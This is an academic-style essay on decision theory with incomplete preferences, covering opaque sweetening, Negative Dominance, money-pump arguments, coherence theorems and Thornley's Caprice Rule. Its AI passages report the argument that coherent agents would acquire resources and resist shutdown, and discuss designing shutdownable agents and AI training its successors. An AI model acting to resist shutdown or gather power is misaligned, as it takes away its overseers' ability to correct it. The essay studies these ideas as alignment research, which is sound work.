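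### A set of utility functions

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. Lederman quotes him as finding it inaccurate about real people and, unlike the other axioms, hard to accept even as a requirement of rationality. Later economists, including Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok in 2004, studied what remains of the theory without it. In the representation they arrived at, the agent has a set U of utility functions, and for any lotteries f and g:

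f ≽ g if and only if the expected utility of f is at least that of g on every function in U

The agent strictly prefers f to g if f has at least as high an expected utility as g on every utility function in the set and a higher one on at least one. If f does better on one function and g does better on another, the agent has no preference between them. If the set contains only one function, the rule is the same as ordinary expected utility.

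Any preferences of this form satisfy Independence, because mixing f and g with the same third lottery shrinks the difference between their expected values by the same factor for every function. The converse needs further assumptions about continuity and the outcomes. For example, Dubra and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover bundles of goods that can grow without limit.

The representation describes the agent's preferences but doesn't specify what the agent should choose when the functions conflict. Suppose the agent has two functions and three options.

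| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

The agent has no preference between any two of these options, so maximality allows all three. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, on which an agent may choose an option only if it is best on at least one function. A is best on u₁ and B is best on u₂, but C is best on neither. C isn't best on any weighted average of the functions either. If u₁ has weight w and u₂ has weight 1 − w, A scores 10w and B scores 10(1 − w), and the higher of these is always at least 5.

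Levi's rule is even stricter than strong maximality. It forbids C, which strong maximality allows because a complete ranking could put C at the top, for instance by ranking each option by its lower score. But C is the only option that does tolerably well on both functions, so a designer who doesn't know which function is right may want the agent to choose it.

In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) objects that an agent that may choose C over A, and C over B, should be allowed to choose C when all three are available. One reason to exclude C, however, is that tossing a fair coin between A and B has an expected utility of 5 on both functions, so the agent prefers the toss to C. If the agent can toss a coin, maximality also excludes C. This preference for the toss is strange, though, because the agent doesn't prefer either A or B to C.

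### Two boxes and a dollar

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) presents the puzzle of opaque sweetening, which arises when an agent with preferential gaps can't see which prize it will get.

Suppose a traveller has no preference between a ticket to Australia and a ticket to South Africa, and adding a dollar to either ticket wouldn't create one. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which ticket goes in which of two boxes, adds a dollar to the right-hand box, and closes both boxes.

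| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Australia | South Africa |
| Right box | South Africa + $1 | Australia + $1 |

According to one argument, the traveller must take the right box. A third box that gave Australia and a dollar on heads, and South Africa and a dollar on tails, would be better than the left box however the coin landed. It would also offer the same prizes as the right box with the same probabilities, so the traveller should be indifferent between the third box and the right one. She should therefore prefer the right box to the left.

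A set of utility functions gives the same answer. Each box offers an even chance of each ticket, so on every function the right box has the higher expected utility, by the value of a dollar. Hare cautiously favours a view of this kind. Doody (2019), in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, summarises it as choosing the option with the best probability distribution over outcomes.

The opposing argument starts from what the traveller would prefer if she could look inside the boxes. If the coin landed heads, she would see Australia in one box and South Africa with a dollar in the other, and she would have no preference. She would also have no preference if it landed tails. She therefore knows that she wouldn't prefer the right box if she had full information, so it seems permissible to take either now. The principle behind this argument, which Hare calls Recognition, is that an agent may take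 either of two options if it has no preference between their prizes in any state.

Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield defended a version of this principle in 2014, as did Miriam Schoenfield. Schoenfield argued that what we care about is achieving value, and that a rule requiring the traveller to take the right box demands more than this, since she is certain that it won't bring her anything better.

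Hare also describes deferentialism, a decision theory that permits choosing the left box. Under this theory, the agent can use different utility functions in different states. Suppose one function assigns 10 to Australia and 0 to South Africa, another does the reverse, and a dollar adds 1 on both. If the traveller uses the first on heads and the second on tails, the left box scores 10 and the right box scores 1. The set-of-functions approach doesn't allow this, because each comparison uses the same function in every state.

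Ralf Bader replied to Schoenfield in 2018 that stochastic dominance alone requires choosing the right box. Roughly, one lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every prize, it offers at least as high a chance of something at least as good as that prize, and for some prize it offers a higher chance. Both boxes offer a 50% chance of something at least as good as plain Australia, but only the right box offers any chance of something at least as good as Australia with a dollar. The same holds for South Africa. This reasoning doesn't use expected values, so even an agent that dislikes risk can accept it.

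In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) challenge the appeal to full information. Suppose one gamble adds a dollar to a prize if a coin lands heads, and another adds it if the coin lands tails. The agent should be indifferent between them now, even though it knows it won't be indifferent once it learns how the coin landed. An agent therefore can't always adopt the attitudes it knows it would have with full information, and a defender of Recognition has to explain why it should do so when the attitude is a lack of preference.

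They also explain why the right box is better even though its prize, whichever it is, is not better than the prize in the left box. Suppose the prizes are careers, with law better paid and poetry more fulfilling. Each box offers the same chance of being a poet, so the boxes are equal in fulfilment. The right box is ahead on pay by a dollar, and nothing the agent cares about favours the left box overall.

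Another argument by Francis and Gustafsson concerns whether it matters which side of the coin brings which ticket. They assume transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle, under which we can ignore states where two gambles give the same prize when comparing them. They also assume that an agent doesn't mind swapping two prizes between equally likely states when one prize is at least as good as the other in every respect. Suppose someone draws a red, green or blue ball, each with probability 1/3.

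| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Australia | South Africa | nothing |
| G2 | nothing | South Africa | Australia |
| G3 | South Africa | nothing | Australia |
| G4 | South Africa | Australia | nothing |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping a ticket with nothing, so the traveller should be indifferent between G1 and G4, which give the same result on blue but swap the two tickets on red and green. So she should not mind which ticket comes with heads and which with tails, even though she can't rank the tickets. This supports the step in the argument for the right box that a defender of Recognition is most likely to reject.

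Deferentialism allows an agent to leave a dollar behind, but it also has a serious problem with gambles that involve only one good. In Lederman's example, Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She can take a bet in which she gains 100 matchsticks if a coin lands heads and loses one if it lands tails. Deferentialism allows her to refuse, because she may evaluate heads with a utility function that gives matchsticks very little value and tails with one that gives them a great deal.

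### Negative Dominance

Someone who takes the right box can still accept a weaker principle, which Lederman calls Negative Dominance. It says that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Preferring the right box satisfies this principle because the traveller prefers Australia with a dollar to plain Australia, even though the two outcomes occur on different sides of the coin.

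Lederman shows that Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence when preferences are incomplete in a certain way. Mira, for example, always wants more marbles and more matchsticks. At the scale of these examples, each extra marble matters to her as much as the last, and the same is true of matchsticks. She neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake. But she has a gap between keeping what she has and giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, and another between keeping what she has and giving up two matchsticks for four marbles. In what Lederman calls the Hard Game, a coin toss decides which of these exchanges she makes.

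On average, she gains one marble and one matchstick from the game, which she would gladly accept. But she doesn't prefer either exchange to what she has, so by Negative Dominance she shouldn't prefer the game. At first Lederman thought the reasoning about averages was clearly at fault. The Hard Game has the same average as a game that gives her four of each on heads and takes two of each on tails, so the average doesn't capture the difference between them.

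He came to see a real puzzle when he found an argument that averages only one good at a time. In the table, each pair gives the change in matchsticks, then the change in marbles. The prizes in each game are equally likely.

| Game | Prizes |
|---|---|
| Die Roll | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) |
| Improved Die Roll | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) |
| Hard Game | (−2, 4), (4, −2) |

1. Mira is indifferent between keeping what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks. The same is true for marbles.
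2. The Die Roll is an equal mixture of these two gambles. By Independence, she is indifferent between it and keeping what she has.
3. The Improved Die Roll adds four marbles to one of the losing prizes and four matchsticks to the other. She therefore prefers it to the Die Roll, and so to keeping what she has.
4. Two prizes in the Improved Die Roll, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks. She is indifferent between an even chance of these and their average, (−2, 4). She is likewise indifferent between an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) and their average, (4, −2).
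5. By Independence, she can replace each pair of prizes with its average. This turns the Improved Die Roll into the Hard Game, so she is indifferent between the two.

Mira therefore prefers the Hard Game to keeping what she has, although she prefers neither of its prizes to what she has. This violates Negative Dominance. The problem remains without the assumption that she values each good steadily, because Lederman proves a version of the result that allows for diminishing value of extra marbles and some aversion to risk.

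Representing preferences with a set of utility functions preserves Independence. Suppose the set contains a function for every pair of positive values a and b, where a is the value of a matchstick and b is the value of a marble. The Hard Game gains one of each on average, so its expected value is a + b, which is positive on every function. Exchanging two marbles for four matchsticks is worth 4a − 2b, which is positive on some functions and negative on others. The agent therefore prefers the game but not the exchange, just as it preferred tossing a coin between A and B to choosing C.

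Lederman finds it hard to explain why Mira should have to want the game when she doesn't want either prize. Francis and Gustafsson think the explanation is simple. In their example, someone chooses between a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday a year, and a coin toss between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. She may be unable to rank the certain job against either of the others but still prefer it to the toss, because she cares about salary and holiday and the toss averages less of both, at $150,000 and 30 days. They think Negative Dominance is mistaken because it depends only on overall preferences between outcomes and not on the reasons for those preferences.

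Lederman also develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence. In this theory, an agent values a game at its average only if the agent can rank every pair of prizes in it. This condition holds for the game that gives four of each or takes two of each, but not for the Hard Game. He proves that the theory is consistent with both Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance.

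The theory also has drawbacks. Mira is indifferent between what she has and each of the two gambles that make up the Die Roll, but not between what she has and the Die Roll itself. People who violate Independence in Allais's example can say that they value the security of a guaranteed payment, but Lederman doesn't see how that could explain Mira's preferences. He also hasn't found a simple formula that represents such preferences, so the theory is harder to build into an agent than a set of utility functions.

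### The dominance argument against incompleteness

Another response is to deny that there are gaps at all. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, a paper earlier titled *Share the Sugar*, use Negative Dominance to argue that betterness is complete. The argument concerns the value of people's lives and has five premises:

- Negative Dominance: one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of it is better than some possible outcome of the other.
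- Personal Good: a lottery is better than another if it gives someone a stochastically dominant prospect and everyone else an equally good one. (The premise applies only if each person has the same chance of existing in both.)
- Incomparability Transmission: if two lives are incomparable, so are two outcomes that differ only in which of those lives one person has.
- Small Improvements: if an outcome is incomparable with two others, we can make it slightly better or worse for someone and leave it incomparable with both.
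- Richness: betterness applies to all the outcomes and lotteries that the argument needs.

Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and "artist+" is a slightly better artist's life. A coin toss determines the lives of two people, Ana and Leo.

| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | artist | banker | artist+ | banker |
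| Leo | banker | artist | artist | banker |

Incomparability Transmission implies that an outcome with one artist and one banker is incomparable both with an outcome with two artists and with an outcome with two bankers. Small Improvements implies that we can improve Ana's life in the two-artist outcome while preserving this incomparability. (A similar argument works if only a slight worsening is possible.) Every outcome of Lottery 2 is then incomparable with every outcome of Lottery 1, so Negative Dominance implies that Lottery 2 isn't better.

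But Lottery 2 gives Ana an even chance of artist+ or banker, while Lottery 1 gives her an even chance of artist or banker. Leo's chances are the same in both, so Personal Good implies that Lottery 2 is better. The premises therefore can't all be true if the two lives are incomparable.

Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument by replacing the banker's life with non-existence. The extended argument counts against views such as same-number utilitarianism, on which adding a person makes two outcomes incomparable. They also replace Ana and Leo with groups of people, so that the argument covers incomparability that doesn't come from individual lives, such as an unsettled trade-off between total welfare and equality.

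A defender of incomparability will probably reject either Negative Dominance or Personal Good, because the argument needs the other premises only for a few ordinary cases. Tarsney and colleagues think giving up Negative Dominance is most natural. In population ethics, Gustafsson himself rejects it and keeps Personal Good. Someone who cares about how things go for each person can say that the overall ranking of outcomes is only a summary and omits the fact that Lottery 2 improves Ana's chances without worsening Leo's.

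People who attribute the hard cases to vagueness can replace Negative Dominance with a weaker principle. It says that one lottery is better than another only if, on every acceptable way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Lottery 2 meets this requirement because one of its outcomes is definitely better than both outcomes of Lottery 1, even if there is no fact about which one. If an artist's life is at least as good as a banker's, it is the heads outcome, and if a banker's life is better, it is the tails outcome.

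Neither Schoenfield nor Bales, Cohen and Handfield can take this option, because their principle about the two boxes implies Negative Dominance. If they accept that some lives are incomparable, they have to reject Personal Good. Bader has told Tarsney and colleagues that he would reject it too.

Egalitarians have a separate reason to reject Personal Good. Suppose one coin toss gives two people either 1 unit of welfare each or 0 each, and a second gives slightly more than 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. Personal Good favours the second toss, which improves both people's prospects but guarantees inequality. This objection is reasonable, but it does little to defend incomparability. In the example of Ana and Leo, only Lottery 1 always gives them different lives. We could remove any remaining inequality from Lottery 2 by making a life in Lottery 1 slightly worse instead of improving Ana's.

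More seriously, the two main premises can conflict even when betterness is complete. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery with infinitely many outcomes. In the first outcome, one person exists with a welfare of −1. In the second, that person has +1 and two new people have −1. In the third, those three have +1 and four new people have −1, and so on. Total welfare is −1 in every outcome, but anyone who exists has a two-thirds chance of a good life, because each outcome is two-thirds as likely as the one before. If we reverse all the signs, total welfare is always +1, but anyone who exists has only a one-third chance of a good life.

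Personal Good implies that the lottery in which total welfare is always negative is better. If outcomes with higher total welfare are better, Negative Dominance implies that this lottery can't be better. So at least one of the two principles has exceptions, and someone who already has to limit one of them for infinite cases may be more willing to limit it in Ana and Leo's case too.

A designer can adopt Negative Dominance for an agent without deciding whether it is true of value. Lederman cites Thornley's work in population ethics as accepting incompleteness and rejecting Negative Dominance. Thornley's proposal for shutdownable agents, however, uses the principle to extend gaps between trajectories to lotteries over those trajectories. But Mira's case is about whether a set of preferences is consistent, so it applies to machines too. An agent that has gaps like hers and values each good steadily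 can satisfy Negative Dominance only by violating Independence.

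## Money pumps against incomplete preferences

An agent with incomplete preferences may be willing to swap options that it does not rank against each other. A trader can try to use such swaps to return the agent to its original option with less money, even if the agent's preferences contain no cycle. Some philosophers conclude from this that rational preferences must be complete. Some AI researchers have gone further and predicted that advanced agents will maximise expected utility.

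### Two swaps and a dollar

Suppose a collector owns a Fabergé egg and a dealer has found her long-lost wedding album. She has no preference between them, and a dollar more or less on either side doesn't create one. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg with a dollar's fee A−. The dealer tells her in advance that he will make two offers:

1. She may swap the egg for the album.
2. If she does, she may swap the album for the egg and pay a dollar.

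She may accept the first offer because she doesn't prefer A to B, and the second because she doesn't prefer B to A−. If she accepts both, she has paid a dollar for an egg she could have kept for free. Thornley's forum post *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) credits this pump to Ruth Chang.

The collector may make each swap, but she could also refuse either one without acting against her preferences. The academic with cyclic preferences, by contrast, wanted every trade the dean offered. If the collector decided each time by tossing a fair coin, she would have a 50% chance of keeping the egg, a 25% chance of ending up with the album, and a 25% chance of losing a dollar. The dealer also takes a risk, because he may end up trading the album for the egg without making any money.

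In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls a pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. He agrees that a non-forcing pump makes a poor exploitation scheme, so he uses the collector's predicament to build a forcing one.

### Which swap was the mistake?

Suppose the collector makes both swaps. Gustafsson uses four premises to work out where she went wrong:

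- Single sourings: it is irrational to make both swaps knowingly, since she ends up with A− when she could have had A.
- Decomposition: if an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational but its series of choices is not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach.
- Future-choice independence: whether a choice is rational may depend on what the agent expects to choose later, but not on what it actually goes on to choose.

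If her beliefs and preferences are rational, the first two premises imply that at least one swap was irrational. Separability implies that the second swap was not irrational, because she could no longer keep the egg for free and had no preference between the remaining options. So her mistake was giving up the egg. Future-choice independence implies that this was a mistake even if she would have kept the album.

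Under the resulting principle of precaution, an agent shouldn't give up an option to reach a later choice in which it might rationally take a worse version of that option, unless the later choice also offers something it prefers to the worse version. A collector who follows this principle keeps her egg, so the two-swap pump fails, but a dealer can still exploit her caution.

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

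In the Precaution Money Pump, the dealer makes up to four offers and stops as soon as the collector accepts one. If she refuses them all, she keeps the egg for free.

| Offer | What she has if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | egg, $1 poorer |
| 2 | egg, $2 poorer |
| 3 | album |
| 4 | album, $1 poorer |

She prefers a smaller fee to a larger one for the same item, but none of these fees creates a preference between the egg and the album. She knows the whole sequence and reasons backwards.

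At offer 4, she would choose between the egg for free and the album with a fee. She has no preference between them, so she might choose either. Refusing offer 3 could leave her paying for an album she could have had for free, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the album. Precaution therefore requires her to accept offer 3.

At offer 2, she would therefore face a choice between the egg for $2 and the album for free, and again she might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could leave her paying $2 for the egg, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to paying $1 for it. So she pays $1 to keep what she already had. She would rather refuse every offer, but she expects she would take the album at offer 3.

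We saw with cyclic preferences that critics object to pumps that require the agent to trust its own rationality after an irrational choice. Gustafsson avoids this with a proof by contradiction. Suppose the collector could rationally refuse offers 1, 2 and 3. She could then reach offer 4, so precaution would make it irrational to refuse offer 3. So if she could rationally reach offer 3, she would have to accept it. But then precaution would make it irrational to refuse offer 1, so she couldn't rationally reach offer 3. The remaining possibility is that she can rationally refuse offer 1 but not offer 2. She would then pay $2 instead of $1, so refusing offer 1 is irrational in this case too.

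As with cyclic preferences, a dealer can add rounds until the agent pays a large sum at the beginning, as long as small differences in money never make the incomparable options comparable.

The argument also assumes that gaps are symmetrical. If the gap remains when a small fee is added to the egg, it must also remain when some small fee is added to the album. Gustafsson reasons that whatever makes the comparison perplexing should persist after a small loss on either side. The global gaps that Thornley wants between trajectories of different lengths are symmetrical, so the assumption holds for them even if lopsided gaps are conceivable.

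Precaution is easier to question. Suppose the collector knows she never parts with a family heirloom once she has it. Swapping the egg for the album then looks like an ordinary exchange between two things she can't rank, yet precaution still forbids it. Gustafsson replies that his argument makes no assumptions about what she believes. He adds that if her habit made it irrational to give up the album later, separability would be false.

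Excellent evidence of what she will do may be enough, though, even if her habit doesn't bind her. If she then surprises herself and pays for the egg, we can blame her reasonable but false belief about her own behaviour, and it is less clear that the two swaps were irrational. An artificial agent may have even better evidence about what it will do if its designer has fixed how it breaks ties.

To get from one bad outcome to a conclusion about preferences, Gustafsson also needs the principle that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to choose irrationally in even one possible situation, however unlikely. He says his argument against cycles isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, and his argument for completeness relies on the same principle. It is therefore hard to use either argument to predict what a machine will do.

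### The dispute over coherence theorems

AI researchers have nevertheless made such predictions for years. In 2007, Steve Omohundro claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the requirement that an agent have no "vulnerabilities", meaning ways to lose resources without benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued that many "coherence theorems" support the same conclusion. On this view, if we can't describe an agent as maximising expected utility, the agent must sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Sufficiently capable agents would avoid such strategies, so they would behave like expected-utility maximisers. People who accept this argument often add that such agents will tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown.

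Thornley replies that there is no such theorem. He goes through the results that people cite and finds that each falls short.

| Result | Conclusion | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | Assumes completeness and doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other axioms | Don't mention dominated strategies |
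| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

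The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, but it doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences. According to Thornley, Omohundro's derivation has a similar problem because it overlooks completeness and treats any ranking without cycles as if it ranked every pair of options.

One commenter on the post objected that coherence theorems are easy to prove, and gave an example. Suppose that for any two possible worlds, there is an amount of money an agent would pay to move from the first to the second, which is negative if the agent would have to be paid to move. If no series of moves that returns the agent to its starting world makes it pay overall, then it can't be willing to pay for each of three moves that form a circle, because those moves would be a money pump.

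Thornley agreed that this is a theorem but pointed out that it only rules out cycles. It also assumes completeness, as the commenter acknowledged, because the agent puts a price on every move. By the end the two agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether leaving completeness out of an informal summary is an error. The omission may be harmless in many discussions, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to build an agent with gaps in its preferences.

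Gustafsson argues more carefully, but his arguments depend on substantial premises that a machine might not satisfy. Thornley also notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. If an agent can safely leave its preferences incomplete, those arguments don't show that it must satisfy these three axioms either.

### Will capable agents avoid exploitation?

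*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) divides the prediction into two main claims. The first is that an agent that violates any of the four axioms is vulnerable to a guaranteed loss. The second is that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks) will avoid such losses.

Bales rejects the first claim because of continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would take B for certain over any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. It may still prefer A minus a penny to B. If so, it will pay the penny to avoid a chance of C, whether that chance is 10%, 0.1% or smaller. This looks odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because paying lowers its risk of C. On completeness, Bales suspects that the money pump succeeds when the aim is to model how an AI behaves, though he doesn't argue the point in detail.

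The second claim has some support. Developers work hard to make systems competent and drop the less capable ones, and AI systems may help to improve their successors. If being exploitable makes an agent less competent, these pressures should make it less exploitable. But Bales doubts that they will make it fully immune. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet those companies survive in competitive markets. He admits that this evidence is only suggestive. A board makes relatively few decisions, whereas a software agent could receive thousands of offers in an hour.

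He also thinks immunity is less valuable than it seems. A money pump harms an agent only if someone runs it or events happen to occur in the wrong order. To run one, a trader has to know the agent's preferences and control the goods involved, so dealers who don't have the collector's album can't exploit her this way. Someone who wants to take advantage of an agent can usually find an easier way, such as lying to it, threatening it or using better knowledge of the stock market. But Bales raises the possibility that an adversary with access to an AI's source code could exploit it more easily.

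Immunity to money pumps also has drawbacks. The effort of achieving it could go into making the agent better at something else, and maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes between enough possible states of the world. Completeness alone requires less than exact maximisation. Gustafsson compares a complete agent to a calculator, which has a procedure for working out each sum when someone asks, rather than storing them all.

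Another problem arises if an AI trains its own successor. Suppose the original prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor without the cycle must lack one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C rather than C to A, it may pay to exchange C for A, which the original considers a change for the worse. Bales concludes that the original may have reason not to remove the cycle.

An agent with gaps doesn't face this last problem. Its successor can rank the egg above the album without giving up any preference the original had, and the original won't prefer any other available option to the one its successor chooses. The agent could therefore complete its preferences without losing anything by its own standards. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on whether it can protect itself in some other way.

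Bales makes the weaker prediction that pressure for competence will make AI less exploitable, especially in situations it often encounters. This prediction is compatible with large gaps wherever nobody can exploit them.

### The Caprice Rule

Thornley proposes a simple defence, now known as the Caprice Rule, under which an agent must not choose any option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

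In the two-swap pump, the collector can still keep the egg or take the album. If she takes the album, she has turned down the free egg, which she prefers to the egg with a fee, so she must refuse the dealer's second offer. If she tosses a coin to decide on the first offer, she ends up with each item half the time and never pays the fee.

The rule also works against the four offers, because it prevents her from paying $2 for the egg after refusing to pay $1 for it, and from paying for the album after refusing it for free. If she refuses offer 1, she will end up with either the egg or the album without paying. Neither is worse for her than the egg with a $1 fee, and the free egg is better. She no longer has a reason to pay as a precaution, because the worse outcomes she was guarding against can't happen.

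Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

Suppose the agent gives up A to reach a choice between B and C. It wouldn't have done so if it preferred A to both, so at least one of them is safe, meaning that the agent doesn't prefer A to it. The rule could make the agent choose the worse option only if, say, C were safe, B weren't, and the agent preferred B to C. But if B isn't safe, the agent prefers A to B, so by transitivity it also prefers A to C. This contradicts the assumption that C is safe.

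The same reasoning works for longer menus. The agent can start with a safe option and keep moving to a better one until none is left. Each improvement is also safe, because anything preferred to it would also be preferred to the option before it.

If the agent's preferences aren't transitive, the rule can require a bad choice. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C. If it gives up A to reach a choice between B and C, the rule forbids B because the agent gave up A, which it prefers to B. The agent must then take C, even though it prefers B to C.

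The rule can also forbid every available option when the collector doesn't foresee what she will be offered. Suppose the dealer unexpectedly takes the album back after the swap and offers only the egg with a $1 fee or a $2 fee. The collector has already turned down the egg with no fee, so the rule forbids both. A designer would have to add a fallback, presumably to pay the lower fee. Thornley would not count this loss against her preferences, since we can blame it on her lack of information.

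### Sticking to a plan

The Caprice Rule is closely related to McClennen's resolute choice, in which an agent makes a plan and keeps to it. The collector might decide in advance to swap the egg for the album and stop there. She would then refuse the dealer's second offer because accepting it wasn't part of her plan.

Resolute choice requires much less of the collector than of the academic with cyclic preferences, who had to refuse a contract she preferred. The collector only has to choose one of two options when she prefers neither to the other.

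Gustafsson objects that what an agent could have had in the past shouldn't affect what it chooses now. Suppose two collectors have the same preferences, but one inherited her album and the other gave up an egg for hers. A dealer offers each of them an egg in exchange for her album and a dollar. Under the Caprice Rule, the first may accept and the second may not, although they have the same options. The egg that the second collector gave up is a sunk cost, so it is hard to see why it should restrict her.

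This is the separability premise again, and it is plausible as a claim about rationality. Thornley replies that a designer doesn't need to reject it. The designer cares whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and it clearly can. If we can train an agent to do this, money pumps give it no reason to complete its preferences, even if a philosopher would call its behaviour irrational.

The reply works for someone choosing how to build an agent. It is less useful for predicting what an agent will be like if nobody trains it to follow the rule. Even if a policy is possible, an agent may not learn it or keep to it in unfamiliar situations. The agent also needs a reliable record of what it has turned down. If it loses that record after giving up the egg, it is in the same position as the collector who inherited her album, and it may pay the dollar.

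Another worry is that the rule in effect changes the agent's preferences. After giving up the egg, the collector always chooses the album over the egg with a fee, which counts as a preference if preference is defined as reliable choice. But if she faced the same pair without having turned anything down, she would still be willing to choose either, so the gap remains in new choices.

We could instead treat "the egg with a fee, after giving up the free one" as a separate outcome that she likes less than the album. With enough such distinctions, we might be able to describe her preferences as complete. Gustafsson allows us to separate two outcomes only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, and he denies that it is rational to care about what one could have kept. Knowing only that an agent can be described this way also doesn't help us predict what it will do, because, as Bales points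 out, we can model any behaviour as maximising expected utility.

The rule can still affect a large part of an agent's behaviour. Each option the agent turns down may rule out others later, and an agent that foresees a long series of choices can take all these restrictions into account from the start. The gaps in its preferences may then make little difference to what it does. This process is called trammelling.

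## Planning ahead with incomplete preferences

How much trammelling occurs depends on how an agent plans. A plan specifies what the agent will do at each choice it might face. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it adopts a plan that it will later depart from, even though it has learned nothing new. An example is a smoker who plans to stop after one more cigarette but will want another as soon as he finishes it. An agent with gaps can be inconsistent even if its preferences don't change, because it may depart from its plan when it merely has no preference for keeping to it.

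### One tree and several ways to choose

When the dealer offers the two swaps, the collector can end up with the egg, the album, or the egg minus a one-dollar fee. She doesn't rank the album against the egg, with or without the fee, so only the egg minus the fee is worse than another outcome she could have had.

A myopic collector considers only the current offer. She may accept or refuse each swap, so she could end up with any of the three.

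She could instead make a plan at the first offer and a new one at the second. At first she would rule out paying the fee, and might plan to take the album and stop. But at the second offer she can no longer get the egg for free, so paying for it is acceptable again. She may then depart from her plan, which makes her dynamically inconsistent.

Backward induction starts from the last choice. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that Thornley's theorems about shutdown assume that agents choose in this way. But the last choice here has no single answer, since she might keep the album or pay for the egg. Under Gustafsson's principle of precaution, she should keep the egg now in case she would pay for it later. Rabinowicz proposed "splitting" the problem and solving it once for each answer. She may take either item now if she would later keep the album, but she should keep the egg if she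 would later pay for it. She then picks the best of the resulting plans and follows it unless she has a positive reason not to.

A resolute collector picks one of the good plans at the start and keeps to it.

| How she chooses | Where she may end up |
|---|---|
| Myopically | egg, album, or egg with fee |
| With a new plan at each offer | egg, album, or egg with fee |
| Backward induction with precaution | egg |
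| Backward induction with splitting | egg or album |
| Resolutely | egg or album |

The last two methods agree here because keeping the album never goes against her preferences. They differ when a plan requires the agent to turn down something it will prefer at the time, as the academic with cyclic preferences had to do. A resolute agent can carry out such a plan, but an agent using backward induction expects to abandon it and so never adopts it.

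Resolute choice makes planning harder to compute. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, explains that an agent can't use dynamic programming, the standard method of solving a long problem by solving its final parts first, if its later choices depend on more than what lies ahead. He proposes versions of resolute choice that are practical to compute, in which the decision maker's successive selves cooperate.

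### A contract over pizza

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by committing itself to more complete ones. In their example, John and David have to choose one pizza together, and their utilities are as follows.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
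| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David receive a series of random offers to swap their current pizza for another, and either can veto a swap. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but don't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes any swap of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any swap of anchovy for pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell treat John and David as "subagents", parts of a single agent that prefers one option to another only when every part does.

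Before the offers begin, John could promise not to veto a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David could promise not to veto a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

This contract may be unfair to one of them if some offers are more common than others. Suppose, to simplify, that they receive just one offer. With probability 1/3 they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and with probability 2/3 they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni.

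| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their vetoes | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/3 | 7/3 |
| Neither does | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 7/3 | 7/3 |
| John doesn't, David does half the time | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 8/3 |

David gains nothing if both give up their vetoes completely. But if a coin toss decides whether David gives up his, the chance of anchovy stays at 2/3 and the only change is that mushroom becomes pepperoni, so both gain.

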